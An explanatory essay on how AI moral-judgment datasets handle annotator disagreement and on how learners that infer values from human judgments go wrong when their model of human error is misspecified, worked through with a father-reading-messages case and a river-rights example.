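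### One split vote, five explanations

Suppose 100 annotators read this sentence: "A father was worried about his 14-year-old daughter, so he read the messages on her phone." Sixty say he acted wrongly and 40 say he didn't.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Some people clicked the wrong button | Ask again | They change their answers |
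| Unclear scenario | "Worried" could mean that he had seen a threat or that she seemed quiet | Add detail | Answers converge |
| Different factual assumptions | Some think that reading messages keeps teenagers safe, and others that it makes them hide things | Ask for reasons, then supply evidence | People who change their minds about the effects also change their verdicts |
| Different moral views, at most one of them true | Some put privacy above safety | Ask for reasons and let annotators confer | They agree about the facts but not the verdict |
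| No single answer | Families may legitimately give children different amounts of privacy | None is decisive | – |

Slips probably explain little of this 60/40 split. If each person departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, then 62.5% of people usually say "wrong" (0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6), so removing the slips would make the majority only slightly larger.

An unclear scenario could explain the entire split between annotators. Suppose 10% of people would condemn the father if a stranger had asked to meet his daughter, and 85% would condemn him if he had no particular reason to worry. If a third of the annotators imagined the stranger and the rest imagined no particular reason to worry, 60% would say "wrong". Adding the stranger to the scenario would remove this ambiguity, but it could also create agreement among people who had disagreed about the original case, so it is better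 to ask annotators what they had assumed before adding anything.

Letting annotators confer can reveal that some of them misread the case or missed a fact. But people may also just give in to the others, so a researcher should ask annotators why they changed their answers.

The last two explanations are the hardest to tell apart. A researcher could ask annotators whether those who disagree with them are mistaken. If nearly all reply that it depends on what the family had agreed about phones, they share a moral principle and the scenario left out a relevant fact. If they reply that both answers are acceptable, that reply is also a moral judgment and could be mistaken too.

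### How the early datasets treated disagreement

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgments. The researchers wanted clear-cut cases, so they avoided topics such as mercy killing and removed examples that divided people. Five workers relabelled each short everyday scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

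This filter treats every kind of disagreement as a defect. It is also less strict than it sounds for the short scenarios. If the population split 60 to 40 on a question, at least four of five annotators would still agree 42% of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases they would agree on the minority's answer. Few such questions may have reached this stage, because the researchers had avoided divisive topics.

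To check whether the labels depended on culture, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India relabel each short scenario in the test set. The workers' majority matched the existing label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. But they had already removed the contested scenarios, so the figure is weak evidence that the two cultures agree about morality in general.

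They also set aside about 1,000 stories with evenly split votes, to test whether models could tell contested cases from clear ones. Models of the time did this poorly. Given one story of each kind, the best model's prediction was less confident for the contested one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) used the same forum but kept the split votes. They collected 32,766 stories with more than 600,000 votes on who was in the wrong, and trained models to predict how the votes would divide. Voters could say they needed more information, but only 2.1% of votes were for that option. That figure may understate how many stories were unclear, since people can fill in missing details without noticing.

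Half of the stories had eight votes or fewer, so even the recorded majority depends partly on who happened to vote. Suppose 60% of the community would blame the story's author and 40% would blame the other person. In a random sample of eight voters, most would blame the other person 17% of the time, and the vote would tie 23% of the time. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the best achievable score, meaning the score of someone who knew how the whole community would divide on each story but not who happened to vote. They inferred the likely divisions from the recorded votes and averaged that score over them.

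On F1, a measure where 1 is perfect, the imaginary predictor scored 0.707, people scored 0.490 and the best model scored 0.305. On a simpler task, choosing the less ethical of two briefly described actions, the best model scored 0.783, against a ceiling of 0.846. The models therefore seem to have struggled mainly with following long stories, rather than with making basic moral comparisons.

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected rules of thumb instead of choosing a verdict for each situation. Workers read 104,000 situations and wrote 292,000 rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Rules for the same situation could conflict. The father's case might have produced both "It's wrong to read someone's private messages" and "Parents should keep their children safe".

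Workers then recorded the judgment that each rule expressed, even if they disagreed with it, and separately estimated how many people would agree. This keeps controversial opinions and marks them as controversial, but each mark is only one worker's guess. The instructions also described rules that more than 90% of people accept as "universally true", although a rule that popular can still be false. Many situations had only a few rules, and *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) found that in most of those situations the rules supported only one side. It added opposing rules by reversing the judgment words.

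Delphi's training data combines these approaches. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* describes a set of 1.7 million judgments from ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and two other datasets, with their existing labels unchanged. It therefore includes both judgments that passed a consensus check and judgments that some of the workers who recorded them may have disagreed with.

Delphi's designers described it as a model of what people judge, not of what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* objects that they confused the two. Conflicting judgments are to be expected when describing people's morals, but no one can endorse both sides when issuing a verdict. Predicting opinion doesn't have to be a moral claim, just as forecasting an election isn't endorsing a candidate. But the objection is fair when a system answers "it's wrong" instead of "most of these annotators would call it wrong".

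### How much do annotators agree?

Raw agreement can mislead, because people who answer at random will sometimes match. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of scenarios. If each says "wrong" half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.8. If each says "wrong" 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa is only 0.44. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa compares more. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works even when annotators have labelled different examples.

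In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues had three people judge each of 500 examples chosen from ETHICS. Pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755. Annotators therefore still disagreed about some examples that had passed the original filter.

In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three annotators answered two questions about the same 100 dilemmas. They reached a kappa of 0.92 on which option would benefit the person described, but only 0.71 on whether that person's role was good, bad or neutral. If the scenarios had been badly unclear, we would expect more disagreement on the first question. This suggests that the annotators disagreed morally, though the second question may also have been vaguer.

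In many recent studies, annotators instead label which moral values a text expresses. Two people can disagree about whether a tweet appeals to loyalty and still agree about what is right. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), by Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, uses 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low to moderate for all five values and lowest for loyalty, authority and purity.

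Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, tested how much of this kind of disagreement comes from the text. They used textual features such as complexity, emotion and irony to predict how divided the annotators would be. The features explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement for tweets, 10% for Reddit posts and 3% for a collection of arguments. More complex texts generally divided annotators more. The unexplained part may come from the annotators' own values, from slips, or from kinds of ambiguity that the features missed.

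### What to do with a split vote

Researchers now have several alternatives to taking the majority's answer. The table applies them to the father who read his daughter's messages.

| Method | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Wrong" | That 40 people disagreed |
| Predicting the distribution | 60% "wrong", 40% "not wrong" | Who disagreed, and why |
| Modelling each annotator | A prediction for each person | Whether a consistent difference is an error |
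| Choosing a jury | Depends on the jurors | Views that the chosen jurors don't hold |
| Asking annotators to check their labels | The vote without the labels they withdraw | Errors that people stand by |

Designers train a model to predict the whole distribution by using "soft" labels, such as 60% and 40%, instead of a single "hard" label. When Lourie and colleagues did this with one language model, it became slightly better at predicting how votes would divide, and its F1 score on the most common answer rose from 0.278 to 0.346. Falk and Lapesa also found that training on soft labels matched the spread of human answers best.

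A predicted vote share of 50% is ambiguous. It may mean that the community is probably split evenly, or that nearly everyone probably agrees but either answer could be the favored one. Lourie and colleagues distinguished these cases by having the model predict a probability distribution over vote shares. With two answers, the model outputs two positive numbers, and the expected share for the first answer is the first number divided by their sum. Outputs of 50 and 50 mean that the true share is probably within about five percentage points of half. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 also give an expected share of 50%, but they imply a 41% chance that more than nine people in ten agree. A designer might collect more labels in the second case to find out which answer most people favor, but more labels would do little to resolve an even split.

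Ren and colleagues modelled each annotator separately by adding a small set of adjustable numbers for each person to a shared language model. When these numbers could represent only a person's general tendency to use each label, the average F1 score for predicting individual labels rose from 62.6 to 66.8 out of 100. When they could also represent how the person responded to the content of a tweet, the score rose to 72.8.

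This is good evidence that the disagreement isn't all random error, because nobody could predict random errors from the annotator's identity. Ren and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects the task's subjectivity. But a person's biases are predictable too. If one annotator always mistook sarcasm for sincerity, the model could learn to predict that, even though it's a mistake and not a legitimate perspective.

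A model can predict individuals' labels well and still miss the cases they disagree on. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to predict whether four annotators would disagree about the values behind an argument. Models that predicted each person's labels and looked for differences had F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.36, worse than random guessing at 0.51. Models that predicted disagreement directly scored 0.65 to 0.80.

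One reason may be that errors accumulate. If a model predicts each of four people correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 52% of the time. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers could balance the training data only for the direct models.

Jury methods make someone choose whose answers count. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, modelled individual annotators who rated online comments for toxicity, and let users specify a jury's composition. The users' juries changed 14% of the classifications.

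The jury's composition could easily decide the father's case. Suppose 40 of the 100 annotators are parents, and 30% of the parents and 80% of the others condemn him. On a jury of six parents and six others, 6.6 jurors would condemn him on average. With nine parents and three others, the average would be 5.1, so we would expect a majority on his side. Parents may understand the danger better, but they also have an interest in parental authority. Choosing the jury therefore requires a view about who judges such cases well or who deserves a say, and we can't get that view from the annotators' labels.

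The most direct attempt to separate error from legitimate variation comes from outside ethics. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, and explain their answers. They later reviewed all the explanations, including their own. The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotators who had chosen it no longer accepted any of their explanations for it, and as legitimate variation if they still accepted at least one.

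If an annotator had misread the story and thought the phone belonged to the father, the same procedure would probably catch the error. It would miss a mistaken moral view that she held sincerely, because she would approve her explanation again. Other annotators might reject her explanation, but then the researcher would have to decide who was right.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. When Machidon and colleagues gave their 500 examples to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, each model matched the majority of the human annotators 88% to 89% of the time. But when people and models condemned an everyday act, they often cited different principles, such as harm, justice or promise-keeping.

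To measure this, the researchers divided the number of principles that two judges both cited by the number that either cited. If one cites harm and justice and the other cites harm and respect, they share one of three principles, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap was 0.69 among the three leading models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between people and models.

People and models do differ in their reasons, but by less than their high agreement on verdicts might suggest, because people also disagree with each other about reasons. The 0.35 figure also includes four weaker models. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. The same is true of people. Still, the difference could matter in a new case. Someone who condemns the father for breaking a promise would excuse him if he had made none, but someone who condemns him for disrespect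 might not.

Models can even score better than most of the people whose labels are used to score them. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, language models generally ranked among the top 25% of nearly 700 annotators at identifying the moral values in texts. This shows that the models match the annotators' collective answer well, but it doesn't show that they would be right when the annotators were collectively wrong.

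### Do moral labels have a ground truth?

Ren and colleagues object to treating a combined label as the "ground truth", the correct answer that designers score a model against. Homayounirad and colleagues go further and draw on value pluralism, the view that people can hold different values without anyone being mistaken. Both are right that a majority vote can hide differences worth knowing about. If the father's case has no single correct answer, a model that labels him wrong with high confidence has learned something false.

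But disagreement among annotators doesn't show that there is no right answer, any more than disagreement about whether polio is contagious does. A majority can be wrong about morality, as majorities that accepted slavery were. A minority can be wrong too, and a method that preserves every perspective also preserves the mistaken ones. If some annotators defended the father because they thought daughters were their fathers' property, few people would want a model to treat that view as a legitimate perspective.

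A soft label doesn't avoid the problem, because the share of people who condemn an act isn't the probability that it is wrong. If the 100 annotators each judged correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others, a 60/40 vote would raise the probability that the father acted wrongly from 50% to 98%. Shared errors would make the vote weaker evidence. A realist can therefore accept soft labels as descriptions of opinion and still think one side is mistaken.

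Combining the labels differently doesn't avoid moral assumptions either. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that designers make moral choices when they decide whose judgments to collect, how to measure them and how to combine them. Even giving every annotator one vote assumes that the daughter's generation and her father's should count in proportion to how many of each signed up.

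Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that people who reasonably reject an AI system's verdict need either an epistemic reason to accept it, which is a reason to think it correct, or a political reason, which is a reason to accept it as legitimate even if it is mistaken. Someone might accept a fair election result for the second kind of reason. Schuster and Kilov argue that, on morally controversial questions, neither kind of reason comes from crowdsourced judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles.

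Their argument holds even if controversial questions have right answers. Two competent doctors can reasonably reach different diagnoses from the same ambiguous scan, even though at least one is wrong. The annotators who disagree about the father may be in the same position. The daughter could then fairly object to a system that sided with him just because most annotators did, even if he was right.

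## What does an AI system learn when its model of moral error is wrong?

An AI system can become almost certain of a false moral claim, and further human judgments may only make it more certain. If its model leaves out a bias that people share, it treats each person's repetition of the same mistake as new evidence. Allowing for the bias in the model prevents this, but only if the designer knows roughly how the bias affects people's answers.

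Suppose two villages share a river, and a rule lets the upstream village take all the water it wants before the downstream village gets any. Suppose also that the rule is in fact unfair. A learner asks 100 upstream villagers about it, and 70 call it fair.

### How confident should the learner be?

If the learner assumes that the villagers judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, every verdict of "fair" multiplies the odds that the rule is fair by 7/3, and every verdict of "unfair" divides them by 7/3. Starting from even odds, the learner ends at (7/3)⁴⁰, or about 520 trillion to one, in favour of the false conclusion.

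A more cautious learner gives a 20% prior probability to a shared bias, such as self-interest, that would produce a 70/30 split whether or not the rule was fair.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Predicted share who say "fair" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, independent judges | 40% | 70% | 66.7% |
| Unfair, independent judges | 40% | 30% | Almost 0% |
| Fair, shared bias | 10% | 70% | 16.7% |
| Unfair, shared bias | 10% | 70% | 16.7% |

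This learner is 83% confident that the rule is fair, and it stays that confident however many more villagers answer 70 to 30, because the three remaining hypotheses all predict that split. If it had given the bias a prior probability of q, its confidence could not have risen above 1 ÷ (1 + q), so even a prior of 1% would have capped it at 99%.

The difference can change what an AI system does. Suppose enforcing the rule would do ten times as much harm if it is unfair as good if it is fair. The system should then enforce the rule only if it is more than 91% confident that the rule is fair, so the first learner would enforce it and the second would not.

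Allowing for a bias of the wrong size helps much less. Suppose a third learner also gives the bias a 20% prior, but expects it to produce a 60/40 split. After 100 verdicts that split 70 to 30, it is 97% confident that the rule is fair. After 1,000 verdicts with the same split, its odds are about 10 billion to one in favor of the rule being fair. The learner concludes that the villagers are not biased because their verdicts don't match the 60/40 split it expects from bias.

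A learner can avoid this by not fixing the numbers in advance. Suppose it treats every reliability from 50% to 100% as equally likely if the villagers judge independently, and every possible split as equally likely if they share a bias. With the same 20% prior on bias, its confidence that the rule is fair will settle at 90%. That is still too high, but the learner never rules out the truth.

### More data and the least bad fit

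These examples illustrate a general result in statistics. If a learner considers a fixed set of hypotheses and the data keep coming from the same source, its confidence will usually concentrate on whichever hypothesis fits the data least badly. To measure how badly a hypothesis fits, statisticians use the divergence

D = Σ actual share × log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. For the first learner, "fair" predicts the 70/30 split exactly, so its divergence is zero. "Unfair" predicts 30/70 and has a divergence of 0.34. Each new verdict therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "fair" by e^0.34, or about 1.4, on average. The rule really is unfair, but the learner has combined that true claim with a false one about how villagers answer when a rule is unfair.

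A designer can sometimes notice that the error model is wrong. If 90 of the 100 villagers had called the rule fair, neither hypothesis would have fitted well, because 90 is more than four standard deviations above the 70 that "fair" predicts. The learner would still have become even more confident. But with a 70/30 split, the false hypothesis fits perfectly, so no test of fit will reveal the mistake.

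A designer also can't find the right hypothesis just by choosing the model that predicts people best. Suppose a student spends 99 days on revision that she hates and sits an exam on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys revising is right on 99 days out of 100. A model with the correct goal but some errors about which days she takes off might be right on only 97. The designer would then choose the first model, which is wrong about what she wants.

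### How much error can a learner tolerate?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate work out how far people's behaviour can depart from the Boltzmann model before a learner that relies on the model goes wrong, even with unlimited data. If the learner only needs to find the best options, people can depart from the model in any way, as long as they choose the best options most often and every option sometimes. If the learner needs to correctly rank every possible way of behaving, it can safely be wrong only about the value of β.

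The upstream villagers fail even the weaker condition. If we treat the true verdict as the best option, they choose it only 30% of the time. Changing β can't help, because every positive β implies that the more common verdict is the true one.

Skalse and Abate had counted any difference between two rankings as an error. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measure the size of the error, from 0 when two reward functions rank every way of behaving identically to 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if a learner is even slightly wrong about either how much people discount future rewards or what people's actions lead to, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

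A simple case shows how a tiny mistake can matter. Suppose a learner assumes that a woman values a reward next year at 90% of the same reward today. One possible reward function assigns 900 to joining a club and −1,000 to the end of her membership a year later. At 90%, the two amounts cancel, so the learner expects her to behave as if neither existed, and nothing she does will count as evidence against this reward function. If the true figure is 91%, joining has a net value of −10, which could outweigh everything she really cares about.

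Small departures from the model can also reverse a close ranking. Suppose that under the Boltzmann model a person would pick the better of two options 50.5% of the time, but a slight habit lowers this to 49.5%. The learner will infer that the worse option is better. This error does little harm if the options are nearly equal in value, but it could do a lot if they differ greatly and the person was barely paying attention. The learner can't tell from her choices alone which is the case.

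Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also prove that a learner can be very wrong about what a person values even when its model of her is almost exactly right, but they consider this unlikely to matter in practice. Suppose a woman can turn a dial to any point between 0 and 1, and a learner sees her choose 0.2. The learner's model of her could be almost exactly right, but miss that she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 0.2. The interval is too narrow to make the model inaccurate overall, but it contains everything the learner has seen. The proof shows that some such person exists for any set of observations like this one, but it needs her quirk to fall exactly where the learner happened to look.

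Their more hopeful result assumes that people's behaviour responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if a steady change in the reward has made someone like an option less, more of the same change can't make her like it more again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

where D is the divergence between people's actual behaviour and what the model predicts for the true reward, and c is a constant that is larger when choices reveal more about the reward. Halving the divergence therefore halves the largest possible average squared error.

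Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted, who overestimated their control over events, or who were still learning the task. They also recorded ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, the learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. They saw no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the estimate.

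This bound is reassuring when the model is nearly right. If villagers were right 68% of the time instead of the assumed 70%, the divergence would be only 0.0009, and the learner would slightly underestimate how unfair the rule is. The real divergence in the example is 0.34, about 360 times as large, so the bound guarantees very little. A designer also couldn't calculate the divergence without knowing the true reward. Hong and colleagues knew where the landing pad was, but nobody has the equivalent information about fairness.

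Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, and for leaving it unclear how often the smoothness condition holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. The two pairs of results are compatible because the pessimistic ones allow almost any reward function, including strange ones like the club's, while the experiments by Hong and colleagues had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out some reward functions might avoid part of the problem, provided the true one is not ruled out. When a system is learning moral truth, deciding which possibilities to rule out is partly a moral decision.

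### Learning the biases from data

A learner with an accurate model of people's biases can learn a lot from their behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that had the correct model of a person's irrationality with learners that always assumed the Boltzmann model. Assuming the wrong model impaired learning much more than the irrational behaviour itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

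Knowing the bias can even reverse the conclusion about the river. Suppose the learner knows that upstream villagers call a rule that benefits them "fair" 95% of the time if it is fair and 70% of the time if it isn't. The 30 villagers who call it unfair are now very telling, because only about five would have done so if it were fair. If the villagers' remaining errors are independent, the odds that the rule is unfair are

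(0.70 ÷ 0.95)⁷⁰ × (0.30 ÷ 0.05)³⁰

or about 115 trillion to one. The first learner was almost as certain of the opposite, from the same verdicts.

The bias is hard to identify. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a full account of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Alternatively, the learner could work out the biases for itself. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this on simulated agents with programmed biases, using their behaviour on several similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, it concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

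We lack this prior knowledge in ethics. To learn that villagers call unfair rules "fair" 70% of the time, a learner would need examples of rules known to be unfair. The examples a designer is sure about are probably the most blatant ones. If villagers judge those well, the learner will trust them too much in less obvious cases, such as the river.

Asking the downstream village too would reveal part of the bias, as comparing plaintiffs with defendants did, but it would not show how far each side is from the truth.

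### Giving suspect verdicts less weight

A designer who can't describe a bias precisely might still recognise verdicts that are likely to be biased, and lower β for those. Suppose the designer of the first learner suspects everyone upstream and lowers β from 1 to 0.05 for all 100 verdicts. The odds that the rule is fair fall from 520 trillion to one to about five to one, but after 1,000 verdicts with the same split, they are over 20 million to one. Lowering β makes each verdict count for less, but the learner still treats the villagers' errors as independent, so it still becomes falsely certain after enough verdicts.

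The method that Horter and colleagues propose is more selective, because it looks at which answer the person chose. A language model estimates the probability d that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner then sets

β = logistic(k × (t − d))

where t is the level of suspicion at which β is halfway between 0 and 1, and k sets how steeply β falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets a β of 0.05. Someone who avoids a common mistake therefore keeps nearly full weight, even on a question that misleads most people.

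Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to expose biases, one of 205 questions and one of about 30,000 test cases. A typical question describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second answer, although it can't be more probable than the first. The researchers simulated annotators who often preferred the biased answer, trained chatbots on their choices, and checked how often the chatbots gave the correct answer.

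| Biased labels for each sound one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

These figures are for the larger set. The same chatbot answered correctly 42% of the time before this training, so the method improved its accuracy even when most of the labels were wrong. On the smaller set, the improvement over the untrained chatbot was not statistically significant, but the test had only 21 questions.

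The method depended heavily on how well the language model recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with over 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to choose t and k, and labelled 20 examples of each bias in the larger set to correct cases where the language model had the direction of the bias backwards.

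Moral questions don't come with answers that could reveal such a reversal. Suppose the language model distrusts the 70 villagers who call the rule fair, because they benefit from it, and trusts the other 30. With the values of β above, the odds become about 2 billion to one that the rule is unfair. If it instead distrusts the 30, perhaps because it thinks they want to seem generous, the odds that the rule is fair are even higher. The villagers' verdicts are the same in both cases, so the opposite conclusions come only from the language model's opinion about which group to distrust.

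Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism when an AI system decides that people didn't mean what they chose. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda question, because the popular answer violates probability theory. Psychologists can also show that self-interest affects judgments of fairness, but a learner can't tell from that which villagers are mistaken.

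### People who are still learning

A learner could instead treat people's moral mistakes as temporary. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies an observer who watches someone find out what she likes. For example, a film fan might try different genres. She learns how much she enjoyed each film, but the observer sees only which films she chose.

What the observer can learn depends on how the fan improves. If her average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn what is best for her almost as quickly as she does, by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite. But no method can guarantee that the observer will learn how much she likes the other options, because someone who nearly always watches thrillers reveals little about whether she prefers comedies or westerns.

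Alternatively, she may always follow the Boltzmann model but start with poor estimates of the rewards and improve them. Suppose β is 1 and she likes thrillers one unit more than comedies. She chooses evenly between them for 100 evenings before she realises this, and then picks thrillers 73% of the time. An observer who uses her overall average will estimate the difference as 0.89 after 1,000 evenings and 0.99 after 10,000, because her early mistakes make up a shrinking share of her choices.

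Both versions assume that experience corrects her. But the upstream villagers learn only that the rule benefits them from each good harvest, not whether it is fair. They may learn something from meeting a downstream farmer whose crops have died, but they can avoid meeting him. Suppose the share of villagers who call the rule fair falls from 70% to 60% over ten years. A learner that assumes people are approaching the truth will trust the later verdicts more. If the share had instead risen to 80% because the village had become more dependent on the water, the same assumption would lead the learner further from the truth.

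### Could a learner see further than its teachers?

If someone had trained an AI system in 1700 on the moral judgments of people who accepted slavery, and it had learned only their rules, it would have accepted slavery too. Some people hope that a system could instead learn how people form moral judgments, including their sympathy and their willingness to give up a principle when shown an inconsistency. Such a system might have become an early abolitionist, as some people with the same upbringing did. But the defenders of slavery could also feel sympathy and follow an argument, so learning to think as people do wouldn't guarantee the right conclusion.

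The river shows how a learner might do better than its teachers. Suppose it asks the same 100 villagers about an identical rule on a river in another country, and 90 of them call that rule unfair. It could fit both sets of verdicts with

P(says "unfair") = logistic(u + k × stake)

where u is how unfair the rule is and the stake is 1 for their own river and 0 for the foreign one. The best fit has u = 2.2 and k = −3.0. Setting the stake to zero, the learner concludes that the rule is unfair in both places, although 70 of the villagers deny it about their own river.

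The learner has found a mistake by comparing the villagers' judgments with one another, so it could not have found one that affected all of those judgments. If the villagers thought that people who live upstream on any river deserve more water, they would approve of the foreign rule too, and the comparison would not reveal the mistake. The model also assumes that the villagers' interests explain the difference in their judgments. The villagers might reply that they know their own river better, and the learner would need other evidence to answer them.

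A designer might mistake the learner's discovery for an error. Developers commonly test a model on verdicts it hasn't seen. If the learner called the villagers' rule unfair, it would match 30% of their verdicts on it, while a model that shared their mistake would match 70%. The more accurate moral judge would look like the worse model, just as an abolitionist system would have looked faulty to many people in 1700. But a system with worse moral judgment than its teachers could fail the same test, so disagreeing with them doesn't show that a system is right.

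Moral realists may expect learners that reason well to reach the same conclusions whatever judgments they start from. Those who think there is no independent moral truth may expect the training data to matter much more. Developers could train separate systems on judgments from different societies and see whether the systems reach the same conclusions. If they do, they might have found the truth, or they might have learned a bias that all the societies share.

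In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to take moral intuitions seriously as data even when nobody can justify them systematically. Anthropic hopes that if a model comes to see further than people do, it will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too. But if a model's reasoning seriously conflicts with basic values that most people share, the model should take this as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This is a rough error model, in which widely shared values are more reliable than a chain of argument that contradicts them.

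That precaution seems sensible, since a clever argument can lead to a terrible conclusion, but it also protects any errors that most people share. Asking a model to argue for an unpopular conclusion instead of acting on it reduces this problem, because people can then examine the reasons. The learner could show the villagers their two sets of verdicts and ask what makes their own river different.
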